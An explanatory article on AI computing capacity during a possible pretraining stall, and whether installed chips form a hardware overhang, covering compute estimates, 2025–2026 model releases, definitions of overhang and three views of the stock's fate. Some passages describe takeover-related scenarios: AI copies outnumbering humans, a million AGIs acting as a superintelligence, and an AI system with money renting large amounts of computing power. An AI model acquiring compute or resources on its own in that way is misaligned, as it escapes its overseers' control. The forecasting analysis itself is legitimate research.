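# AI computing capacity during a pretraining stall, and whether it forms a hardware overhang

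## The 2023–2025 build-out and the doubt about larger pretraining runs

Between 2023 and 2025, AI developers and cloud companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centers. They did so partly because they expected each larger run of pretraining, the first and usually largest stage in training an AI model, to produce a model good enough to repay its cost. A pretraining stall is a period in which larger runs don't repay their cost, whether or not other uses of the same chips are still profitable. People who study AI progress disagree about what would happen to the existing hardware in a stall. It might form a hardware overhang, a stock so large that a new method could scale up on it without waiting for new chips. Other work might use the capacity instead, or the chips might lose their value before anyone found a better use for them.

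### Training, inference and the units of compute

In pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text and other data. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, such as programming exercises, and the training procedure adjusts it toward the attempts that scored well. Developers call RL and other late adjustments post-training. Inference means running the trained model to produce output for customers or the company's own staff. Pretraining, RL, and inference all need data-center chips, so a company that gives more of its chips to one has fewer for the others.

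Researchers count training compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the chips, money and computation behind AI, gives a small worked example. An Nvidia H100, the workhorse chip of the build-out, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, partly because chips wait for data and for one another. The share of peak speed that goes into useful model arithmetic is the model FLOP utilization (MFU), and the example assumes 30%. A hundred H100s working for two months, or about 5.2 million seconds, then perform

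100 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 × 5.2 million ≈ 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

A hundred thousand H100s would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in the same time. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, an eighth as much.

The world's AI chips include several generations from Nvidia as well as Google's and Amazon's own designs. Analysts therefore count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same total peak speed. The unit does not account for memory, networking or utilization, so two sets of chips with the same H100e count can do different amounts of work.

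### The size of the build-out

Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The stock roughly tripled during 2025, and capital spending on AI was heading toward $1 trillion a year in 2026.

The number of those chips that were running can only be guessed. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that about three months passed between delivery of its hardware and the first revenue from it. By late in the year it had cut this to weeks. But a chipmaker may book the sale before that delivery, when the chips go to a server manufacturer. Epoch AI therefore uses two possible lags between sale and operation. With a lag of one quarter, about 16 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025; with a lag of two quarters, about 12 million were. The difference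 from the 20 million sold is mostly hardware on its way into service rather than installed chips standing idle.

Pretraining also did not account for all of this demand. Epoch estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers together had access to less than half of the operating stock. Much of the remainder probably went to smaller developers, recommender systems, and models for images, biology or robotics. Even within the leading laboratories, inference and experiments take a large share. A stall in pretraining would therefore directly affect only part of the 20 million.

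Buyers had to commit to this capacity well before they could use it. Epoch AI's estimates for different kinds of expansion show longer delays for larger investments.

| What the developer needs | Compute investment | Approximate lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
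| A very large data center or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

As a rule of thumb, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to a data center's lead time. One exception is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which built its Colossus data center in Memphis in 122 days. But most companies that want a gigawatt-scale site in 2026 have to begin around 2024, based on a forecast of what the models of 2026 will need. They end up with the buildings and chips even if the forecast is wrong.

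Epoch expects investors to limit this risk by scaling up perhaps tenfold at a time and checking the returns before scaling up again. This limits the damage from a single mistake, but the damage could still be large, because a tenfold step is larger than everything the investor had built before.

### How the doubt arose

For several years, gains from pretraining followed what researchers call scaling laws. These are roughly log-linear, meaning that multiplying compute by a fixed factor gives about the same improvement each time. If one step takes ten times the original compute, the next takes a hundred times. Diminishing returns per dollar were therefore expected from the start. The claim that pretraining has stalled is stronger, because it means the next step is no longer worth its price.

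In the autumn of 2024, news reports said that AI developers no longer saw enough return to keep enlarging their pretraining runs, as Transformer recounts in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* OpenAI's release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 seemed to support those reports, because it was a very large pretrained model and it disappointed many of the people who tried it. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

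Before GPT-5, OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation. Continuing that pattern would have taken GPT-5, released in August 2025, to about 10²⁷ FLOP, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that the model probably used less than even GPT-4.5.

That finding covers only the final training run, which produces the released model. Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably took more total compute than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included. It estimates from press reports of OpenAI's finances that the company's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. So OpenAI's demand for chips was growing even at the point that looked most like a stall.

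GPT-4.5 is the main evidence that larger pretraining runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains, and two other models also support this view. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model had received, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI notes that Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which took more than three times GPT-4's training compute, did not clearly outperform the best models from competing laboratories either. But these models differed from their competitors in more than size. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suspects that xAI tried to compensate for weaker algorithms by spending more money. A mediocre large model is therefore good evidence that scale is insufficient by itself, but weaker evidence that scale adds nothing worthwhile to a good training recipe.

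Epoch prefers another explanation, that pretraining still worked but developers had found a cheaper way to improve models. Until about September 2024, developers of most language models spent roughly 100 times more compute on pretraining than on post-training. Tripling the post-training part of such a budget raises the total by about 2%, while tripling the pretraining part nearly triples it. The RL techniques behind "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer, then made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pretraining. In Epoch's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the old post-training. The tenfold saving on pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark.

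OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch argues that it had neither the time nor the compute for the experiments. Each experiment takes more compute on a larger model, good training tasks take a while to build, and OpenAI was under time pressure because Anthropic was ahead in coding.

A shortage of chips mattered too. You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs (chips like the H100) at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. At the 30% utilization of the earlier example, a three-month run of that size would need about 430,000 H100s. OpenAI would have had to take most of its GPUs away from its customers and its own researchers for three months to train one model.

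If this second explanation is right, the pause was temporary. Epoch AI mentions an estimate that developers could increase RL compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, RL would grow from 1% of the pretraining budget to match it in eight months. After that, tripling RL compute again would no longer be cheap. Epoch therefore forecast in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5, though it noted that a shortage of good data or RL tasks might prevent this. Josh You did not expect a new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027.

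Epoch also observed that data centers had kept growing while training runs had not, so developers had more compute relative to the size of a run, and training compute could rebound sharply. This comes close to the overhang argument, and the method that scales late would be pretraining itself.

### Pretraining in 2026

Developers did go back to larger models. In the spring of 2026, a leak revealed that Anthropic had a model above its Opus line, Claude Mythos, which the blogger thezvi described in *AI #162* as "larger-than-Opus". Anthropic then announced it and limited access to selected partners. On Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks, earlier Claude models follow a clear trend line and Mythos lands above it. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi reads this as the result of a renewed ability to increase size, with Anthropic having worked out how to train such a large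 model effectively. In the model's system card, its accompanying technical document, Anthropic attributes the identifiable gains to human research and withholds the details as sensitive. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement came from size and how much from the new method. Ramez Naam argues that Mythos moved Claude from behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them and did not speed up the field as a whole.

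OpenAI released GPT-5.5, codenamed Spud, on April 23, 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* quotes a pre-release interview in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called Spud "a new pre-train." OpenAI had gone fourteen months without releasing a model built on a completely new pretraining run, a gap reflected in the title of The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. This is consistent with a pause that ended, but it does not establish that Spud was larger than GPT-4.5, since a company can retrain a model from scratch at any size.

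OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the model the product of its largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site. According to Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark told journalists that Astra was the first OpenAI model to use that many chips in pretraining. Clark also said that, on the tests OpenAI monitors during pretraining, Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by more than Sol had improved on earlier models.

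Clark's remark is the most direct evidence on the stall hypothesis because it concerns progress during pretraining, before RL could contribute. But it comes from a company with a product to sell, and it rests on internal tests. The finished model cannot show whether pretraining has stalled, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" together. Still, Jensen Huang, chief executive of OpenAI's supplier Nvidia, said that plans already exist to bring 400,000 GPUs online for what follows Astra (PC Gamer, *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, 2026).

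The amount of compute used to train these models is unknown outside the companies. Epoch AI has found that developers often disclose too little for a direct estimate, and no public estimate in FLOP appears to exist for Mythos, GPT-5.5 or Astra. Calculating one from a chip count also requires the length of the run, the utilization and the speed of the chips in the number format used. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives a training run of 90 to 120 days and a cost of $500 million to $1 billion for Astra, but the cost is the number of chip-hours multiplied by an assumed price of $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour. Forum commentators infer model sizes from API prices and from the servers that a model seems to require. One such estimate places GPT-5.5 in the size class of Claude Opus 4.

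Larger runs could still disappoint later for reasons other than hardware. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of model recipes and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 passed 10²⁶ FLOP, ten million times as much, in February 2025, so the ratio between the two factors may not hold at the frontier. If it holds even roughly, a laboratory that ran short of better data could find that its next pretraining run brought too little improvement for its cost, however many chips it had.

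As of late 2026, a general pretraining stall is still a hypothesis. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 made it plausible, but the models of 2026 are evidence that it has not happened yet. Today's scarcity of compute does not show how the installed chips would be used if a stall occurred.

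## What counts as a hardware overhang

Epoch AI observed in 2025 that data centers kept growing while training runs stayed the same size, which is one kind of hardware overhang. People have used the term for other things since at least 2010. The older uses concern how many copies of some future software the world's computers could run once it exists. A newer use concerns how much larger the next training run could be. Today's chips may form an overhang in one sense and not in another.

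### Late software and waiting hardware

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) responded to a forecast by several prominent AI researchers. They expected processing power beyond that of the human brain to become cheap within a few decades and suitable software to follow within about two more decades, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060.

Sandberg's own summary of the argument, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), casts doubt on whether more hardware leads to better software. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. He suspected that progress depended on rare insights and on experiments that must be done in sequence, so ten thousand people working for one year probably couldn't do what a thousand people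 do in ten years.

What happens after the first human-level AI depends on whether hardware or software was scarce. If hardware was scarce, the first system will need about as much computing power as its developers can afford. They will have little left to run more copies, and further growth will have to wait for more hardware. If software was scarce, hardware will have kept improving for years after it became sufficient. Once the software exists, developers can immediately run many copies of it, or faster and larger versions. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang" and concluded that a late breakthrough would be more abrupt than an early one.

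Other writers made the same argument with different emphases. Salamon (2011) stressed speed, since the existing hardware might run AI systems that think much faster than people do. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, stressed numbers, since AIs could be copied across cheap hardware until they outnumbered humans. *Hardware overhang* (2018), from the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time the software does.

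Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives hardware overhang as one reason to expect a fast transition from human-level AI to far more capable AI. A project with working software might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more computers. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post on the book, Bostrom also reasoned that faster hardware progress would probably leave a larger overhang.

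In an early discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, a post from the same group, one participant objected that if hardware is cheap and can partly replace good software, developers should be using a lot of it before they reach human-level AI, so most of the surplus will be gone by then. Another participant suggested that the ability to use the hardware might arrive all at once, but conceded that this jump would need an explanation.

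The objection to expecting a hardware overhang depends on extra hardware still being worth using under the old method. In a pretraining stall, that would no longer be true for pretraining, so developers would have a reason to keep their runs smaller than their chips allow. They might still want every chip for other work, so a surplus relative to pretraining would not necessarily be a surplus overall.

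The present stock also has a different origin from the one Sandberg had in mind. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* extends the idea to any technology that pauses while one of its inputs keeps improving. In 2010 that input was general-purpose computing, which people expected to get cheaper whether or not AI research succeeded. AI companies bought much of the hardware of 2023–2025 specifically for AI and already have uses for it. If those uses proved disappointing, the companies would probably order less, so a long stall would not automatically add to the stock.

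### A larger training run or more copies

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses the word in the newer sense. An overhang exists to the extent that leading laboratories could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by scaling up training compute. This definition doesn't require anyone to have already finished the software for a powerful AI system. The overhang can be measured in orders of magnitude, so a laboratory that could quickly go from a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP to one of 10²⁸ has an overhang of two.

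This is a different quantity from the number of copies that the hardware could run. Suppose that *K* chips are available, that the largest earlier run used *k* chips for the same length of time as the next one, and that each running copy of the finished system occupies *m* chips on average. Then

training overhang = *K* / *k*

running overhang = *K* / *m*.

Two invented systems show how far apart these can be.

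| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips available (*K*) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chips in the largest earlier run (*k*) | 500,000 | 10,000 |
| Chips per running copy (*m*) | 10 | 50,000 |
| Training overhang | 2× | 100× |
| Running overhang | 100,000 copies | 20 copies |

System A is like a language model that its developer has scaled up for years. The next training run can be only twice as large, but the developer can run a hundred thousand copies of the current model. System B is a new method that researchers have tried only at small scale, and it performs a huge search every time it runs. Its developer can train a version with a hundred times the compute but can run only twenty copies of the existing one, and the larger version might need even more chips per copy.

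With present-day language models, a large training run by itself leaves a running overhang. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a fragment of text), and generating a token takes about two per parameter. The chips that trained a model on 20 trillion tokens in 100 days could therefore generate about 60 trillion tokens in the next 100 days at the same utilization. That is roughly 7 million tokens per second, or 140,000 copies writing 50 tokens per second each. Generation usually uses the chips less efficiently, so the real number would be lower but still large.

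This weakens half of the 2010 argument. Sandberg assumed that running the first system would take nearly all the hardware its developers could afford, so he expected developers who were short of hardware to have little left for extra copies. If training takes nearly all of it instead, those chips become available to run copies when training ends.

The running overhang also depends heavily on how efficient the software is. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, cite estimates of 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second for the human brain. The fastest supercomputer of November 2012 reached about 10¹⁶, which would be a hundred brains on the low estimate and a tenth of a brain on the high one. They caution that operations in a brain and on a computer aren't directly comparable. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 have a combined peak of about 2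 × 10²² operations per second, which would be 200 million brains on the low estimate and 200,000 on the high one. We can't infer from either number how many AI systems of human ability those chips could run, because nobody knows how many operations the software would need.

The entry on computing overhang at LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality, defines an overhang only in terms of efficiency, as a situation in which new algorithms can exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than before. Its example is a benchmark problem in production planning, which computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. Algorithmic improvements like this lower *m*, so the same chips can run more copies. The example is good evidence that algorithms can leave a lot of room for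 improvement, but it gives little reason to expect the improvement to come suddenly, since this one took fifteen years.

### Idle chips and chips in use

The formulas don't specify which chips count toward *K*. On a strict reading, *K* includes only idle compute, meaning chips that have power and are ready to run but doing no work. On a broad reading, it also includes redeployable compute, meaning chips in use that their controller could move to another task quickly and at an acceptable cost.

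Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, 95% of them busy serving customers, and its largest training run so far used 10,000. On the strict reading, it has no training overhang. At most 5,000 chips are spare, too few to repeat that run, and some of those are probably held back to replace failed machines or handle busy hours. On the other reading, it has a tenfold overhang, because it could train on all 100,000 chips if it were willing to stop serving customers altogether.

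The strict reading ignores that owners of hardware often change what they use it for. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes how the World Wide Web spread fast in the 1990s because computers were already common in homes and offices, many of them connected to modems or networks. People were already using those machines for AOL, CompuServe and company e-mail, but the web could still spread on them without waiting for new ones. The phrase "can be diverted" in AI Impacts' definition fits this case well.

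The comparison also shows that a broad reading needs a limit on the cost of diverting chips. Someone who looked at a web page could go back to e-mail a minute later, but a large training run occupies its chips for weeks or months, and the customers who had been using them would have to go elsewhere. Without a limit, every suitable chip in the world would count, including those that their owners would never give up. Measured utilization alone therefore can't establish whether there is an overhang, because chips in use could be diverted to training and idle chips may be needed as spares.

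### Share, time and cost

A measure that comes in degrees removes the need to choose between the two readings. Let *s*(*t*, *c*) be the share of a stock that its controller could redirect within time *t* at a cost of at most *c* per chip-hour. The cost includes lost revenue, penalties owed to customers and the work of moving to the new task. When *t* and *c* are close to zero, *s* includes little more than idle chips. As both limits rise, it includes more of the chips in use.

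For the company with 100,000 chips, the numbers might look like this (they are invented, like the company):

| Current use | Chips | Time to redirect | Cost per chip-hour | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | an hour | about $0 | 5% |
| Free users and jobs that can wait | 25,000 | a day | $1 | 30% |
| Paying customers without guaranteed capacity | 45,000 | a month | $4 | 75% |
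| Customers with guaranteed capacity | 25,000 | a month | $10 | 100% |

If the company can wait a month and will pay up to $4 per chip-hour, it can redirect 75,000 chips and train at 7.5 times the scale of its earlier run. Keeping them for 90 days would cost about $440 million. The company would be unlikely to pay that much for a method that made its models slightly better, but it might if the method could make its current product worthless. The size of the overhang depends partly on how good the discovery is, which nobody can know in advance.

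The cost of compute would probably also rise as developers tried to obtain more of it. Bostrom expected that once copies of an AI system earned money, investors would bid up the price of hardware toward the income from one more copy. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, production bottlenecks make the cost of expanding the compute stock rise nonlinearly with the rate of investment. The cost of redirecting existing chips is likely to follow a similar curve, starting low and rising steeply once important customers are affected.

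How long the new task needs the chips also matters. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that an AI system with money could rent a lot of computing power for a short time and get a much bigger boost than its budget would otherwise suggest. At $3 per chip-hour, $72 million pays for 10,000 chips for 100 days or a million chips for one day, provided that a million are available to rent and the price doesn't change. A one-day burst could be useful for running many copies of an AI system. It is much less useful for training, because each update to the model builds on the one before, so adding chips shortens the work only up to a point.

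### Whether to drop the term

Some people who work on AI forecasting would rather avoid the word "overhang" because it is ambiguous. "Compute overhang" could mean that the next training run could be much larger, that existing chips could run a great many copies of a model, or that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The third claim means little until someone specifies which methods are available, since good enough methods might need only a small amount of hardware. These people think it would be clearer to make a specific claim, such as "the next run could be ten times larger."

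Writers can answer most of the objection by defining the term. AI Impacts, for example, acknowledges in *Cruxes for overhang* that the word has many meanings and then specifies the one it will use. "Overhang" is still a useful name for what the different cases share, which is that AI could advance faster for a while without waiting for new chips.

The definition of a hardware overhang needs a threshold, because scale would grow somewhat anyway. If the stock of AI chips keeps tripling each year, as it roughly did in 2025, a threefold training overhang equals about one year of growth and a tenfold one about two, so a twofold overhang barely counts as one. A claim about a particular company should also specify the method, whether the chips are to train it or run it, and how soon and at what cost the company could free them. For example, the claim might be that a company could redirect 75,000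 chips within a month, at up to $4 per chip-hour, to train a new method at 7.5 times the previous scale. Others could check that against the company's contracts and accounts.

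## Three views of what a stall would do to the installed stock

A company can redirect 75,000 chips to a new method only if it still has them in working order when the method appears. During a pretraining stall, a new method might take years to appear, and people disagree about what would happen to the hardware in the meantime.

On the reserve view, the chips stay in place, and a successor method (a later way of building AI that gains more from added compute than pretraining does at that point) can use them almost at once. On the absorption view, reinforcement learning, inference and experiments use every chip freed from pretraining, so no surplus builds up. On the decay view, a stall drives away customers and lenders, and the chips age or lose their value before anyone finds a successor.

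Few of these writers had a pretraining stall in mind. Some expected scaling to keep working, and others were writing about financial markets, so applying their arguments to a stall takes an extra step or two of reasoning.

### The reserve view

The argument for a reserve has four premises.

1. AI companies bought their chips for today's methods, but the chips can run many other kinds of program.
2. If pretraining stalls, the training runs stop growing and the chips remain.
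3. Researchers can find and test a better method on a small fraction of those chips.
4. Once the method works, the people who control the rest will see what it is worth and give it much of their stock.

The method's first large run can therefore be far bigger than the experiments that led to it. When that run ends, the same chips can run a huge number of copies of the resulting model.

In *Are We in an AI Overhang?* (2020), Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher in London, argued that AI projects could suddenly become much larger simply because people recognised what was already possible. He described an overhang as a period in which people have been able to build transformative AI for quite some time but haven't, because nobody has realised it's possible. He thought OpenAI's language model GPT-3 would make them realise it, and that Google, Facebook and similar companies would then start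 projects a hundred times larger within months.

He based this on a comparison of budgets. Training GPT-3 had taken an estimated $5 million of computing. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together were spending very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital equipment, so they could easily afford a $1 billion project. *Are we in an AI overhang?* also discusses possible obstacles, including chip supply. Jones estimated that GPT-3 had needed about 1% of the chips that Nvidia sold to data centers in a quarter. At that rate, one project a hundred times larger would have taken a whole quarter's sales, and he thought several at once could use up the supply.

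So the surplus in 2020 was mainly money, and companies would have had to wait for many of the chips. The chips now exist, but capital spending takes up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the build-out, according to Epoch AI. The developer of a successor method would have much more hardware available and less unspent money than the companies Jones described, and would probably have to take chips from other projects.

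Nine months after the essay, Jones conceded that events had fallen well short of his fears and a hundredfold increase within 18 months looked very unlikely. He still believed that companies could afford vastly larger projects, but convincing the people who controlled the budgets had proved much harder than he expected. One commenter on the essay had anticipated this difficulty, arguing that Google's AI laboratories had the money but didn't believe that scale alone would make simple methods powerful. Chip owners might be just as hard to convince after a stall, especially if they had recently lost money on another theory about scale.

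The part of the argument about copies doesn't depend on a new method. The pseudonymous writer devrandom, in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024), assumed that something like a language model would reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human ability across most kinds of work. The post then asks how many copies the training hardware could run. The example is Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters that Meta trained on a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs. One H100 can generate about 2,000 tokens per second. If each copy needs 40 tokens per second, the cluster can run

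(2,000 / 40) × 24,000 = 1,200,000 copies.

This is almost nine times the 140,000 copies in the earlier example of a language model trained for 100 days. Most of the difference is because the cluster was large for such a small model. At 30% utilization, 24,000 H100s could train a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens in about ten days. Meta was also training a 400-billion-parameter model at the time. If the work per token rises in proportion to the number of parameters, the cluster could run about 210,000 copies of that model.

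If an AGI could learn from much less data than Llama 3 did, its developer could train it on a smaller cluster, which would run fewer copies. To check whether this is likely, devrandom estimated that a person takes in about 6 × 10¹⁵ bits over twenty years, mostly through the eyes, at 10 million bits per second. Llama 3's training text came to about 2 × 10¹⁴ bits. A system that learned as people do would therefore not obviously need less data than Llama 3, and might need more.

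In devrandom's view, a million AGIs could divide tasks among themselves and together amount to a superintelligence. They would have an advantage over human organisations because their parameters are identical, so an improvement to one copy would work in all the others.

Commenters on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* doubted both how many copies could run and what they could do. Copies on the same machines can share the model's parameters, but each needs its own memory for the text it is working on. One commenter considered a model with 100 trillion parameters, about the scale of the brain, whose copies each needed working memory equal to 1% of the model's size. A million copies would then take around 10 million GPUs, half the number of H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. Another commenter pointed out that combining many instances of GPT-4 had not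 produced anything much smarter than GPT-4. He expected a population of AGIs to resemble a large organisation, which does more work than one person but isn't much more intelligent.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, expects a reserve for a different reason. He thinks language models will never become AGI, however much compute and extra training they get. People can found a company and build it up to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without help from another intelligent being, and he doesn't expect language models to manage this. The human brain shows that some learning algorithm can. The algorithm has to be fairly simple, because its design fits in a rather small genome, yet it enabled people to invent farming, science and rockets. Researchers haven't worked out how it makes this possible. Byrnes expects that someone eventually will, and that the scaling laws of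 language models won't apply to the new method.

Byrnes guesses that one gaming GPU could run such an AI at human level and human speed, and could also train it from scratch. If so, existing chips could run hundreds of millions of copies. He bases this on his views about which computations the brain performs, and other people's views lead to very different numbers. For example, the brain has about 100 trillion synapses. If each one corresponds to a one-byte parameter, a single copy fills the memory of about 1,250 H100s, and 20 million H100s would hold only 16,000 copies with separate memories.

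If Byrnes is right, the first training run won't need the installed stock. He expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to carry out such a run, and none of them would need a cloud company's chips. The stock would matter afterwards, when someone wanted to run copies of the trained system.

Byrnes and devrandom draw opposite conclusions from the possibility that a new method needs little compute. This possibility is one reason devrandom expects a smaller overhang, because the developer's own training cluster would be smaller and could run fewer copies. Byrnes counts all the chips in the world, and a smaller training run wouldn't reduce their number.

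### The absorption view

An AI company with spare chips in 2026 would have had little trouble finding a taker. Steve Newman reports in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* that installed AI capacity doubles every seven months and demand is growing even faster. He attributes the growth in demand to agents, which can work for minutes or hours on a single request. A software engineer who keeps several agents busy can easily use more tokens in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year.

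Newman uses "overhang" to mean resources that existed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and that AI companies could quickly put to use. Chip factories could switch to making AI chips, vast amounts of text were already digital, and most office work already took place on computers. The AI industry has been using up these resources ever since, and Newman thinks they may run out over the next few years. The industry drew on them to make today's AI chips, which are already in heavy use.

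For a stall, the argument goes like this:

1. Pretraining, RL, inference and experiments compete for the same chips.
2. A pretraining stall makes only one of these uses less attractive.
3. The other uses are short of chips, and their needs grow at least as fast as the supply.
4. RL and experiments also make models better, so AI goes on improving.

Other work would therefore use the chips as soon as pretraining stopped using them. When a successor method arrived, it would have no unused chips to expand onto, and progress would not have paused for long beforehand.

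A stall might also free few chips compared with ordinary growth. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI grew from about 400,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to about 1.7 million a year later. If the company had permanently stopped pretraining runs of 10²⁷ FLOP, it would have freed about 430,000 chips, equal to about four months of that growth.

The leading laboratories also want chips that other companies now use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share was growing. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would have 40% after about two and a half years and about 80% within five.

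xAI has already agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Newman says this is because xAI had become so unimportant as an AI developer that it couldn't use Colossus 1. The deal shows that a competitor can quickly take over the capacity of a company whose models disappoint.

Anthropic wanted the chips because its own products were selling well, so this is weaker evidence about a stall that affects everyone. If AI in general needed less capacity than companies had built, those companies would all be looking for buyers at once. Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's shareholders in 2026 that the company would be willing to resell its excess capacity if it had overspent. In an industry-wide slump, Amazon, Microsoft and Google would probably have excess capacity to sell too.

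Epoch gives a reason to expect progress to continue without a gap. Once the leading laboratories use most of the world's AI compute, they can grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch thinks progress might then slow but doesn't expect it to stop. Even with flat spending, the stock can grow for years, chips will improve, and companies can research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute. Epoch is describing a shortage of chips, whereas in a pretraining stall chips might be plentiful but using them for pretraining would give disappointing results. The point about fixed compute still applies, provided that research continues to produce better models.

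That condition might fail. RL starts from a pretrained model and could run into diminishing returns of its own. Developers would then have less reason to give it more chips, and inference would have to use those chips instead. Having models work longer on each problem could make this happen, but only if customers thought the better answers were worth paying for.

Newman also thinks a startup could use a new approach to overtake OpenAI and Anthropic, but he considers it at least as likely that the current leaders would adopt the idea themselves. In that case the approach might begin as one more experiment in a laboratory that already had several uses for each chip. The laboratory could give it more compute whenever it produced good results, and outsiders might never notice a jump.

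### The decay view

The decay view starts from the possibility that no one would use the chips if customers and investors lost confidence in AI generally.

1. Companies and their lenders pay for chips largely because they expect future models to be much more valuable than present ones.
2. A pretraining stall would undermine that expectation, so revenue and credit would both fall.
3. Companies would stop ordering chips, and those they already had would grow old or pass to creditors.
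4. Finding a successor method would take longer than the useful life of the chips.

By the time the successor arrived, little of the present stock would be worth using. The successor's developers would have to order new hardware and wait for it, as the developers of language models did.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that investors will scale up step by step. If they do, orders would probably fall fairly quickly after bad news, but deliveries would fall later because of the long lead times. The installed stock could therefore keep growing for a while after the stall began, even as existing chips aged.

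Writers who expect an AI crash make claims of very different strength. In *Thin Spots In the AI Bubble* (2025), the software developer Tim Bray assumes the bubble will pop and focuses on how far the damage will spread and what will follow. His worries include the fragility of GPUs and the use of special-purpose vehicles, separate companies that hold debt to keep it off the main company's books. Storm, in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, argues that the data-center boom is creating a bubble that will hurt society as well as investors when it pops.

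A crash could ruin investors and leave the equipment as useful as before. After the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, fiber-optic cables lay unused for years, and they are now part of the foundation of the internet. They were the kind of reserve that Jones or devrandom might have in mind. *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) reports that Paul Kedrosky, managing partner of the investment firm SK Ventures, argues that AI data centers, unlike the cables, won't retain the same potential for use over time. Of the claims made by people who expect a crash, his is the most relevant to a hardware overhang, because it concerns the equipment itself.

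The same article mentions that an OpenAI executive suggested the company might need the US government to back its borrowing if the chips became outdated too soon. OpenAI quickly tried to take this back.

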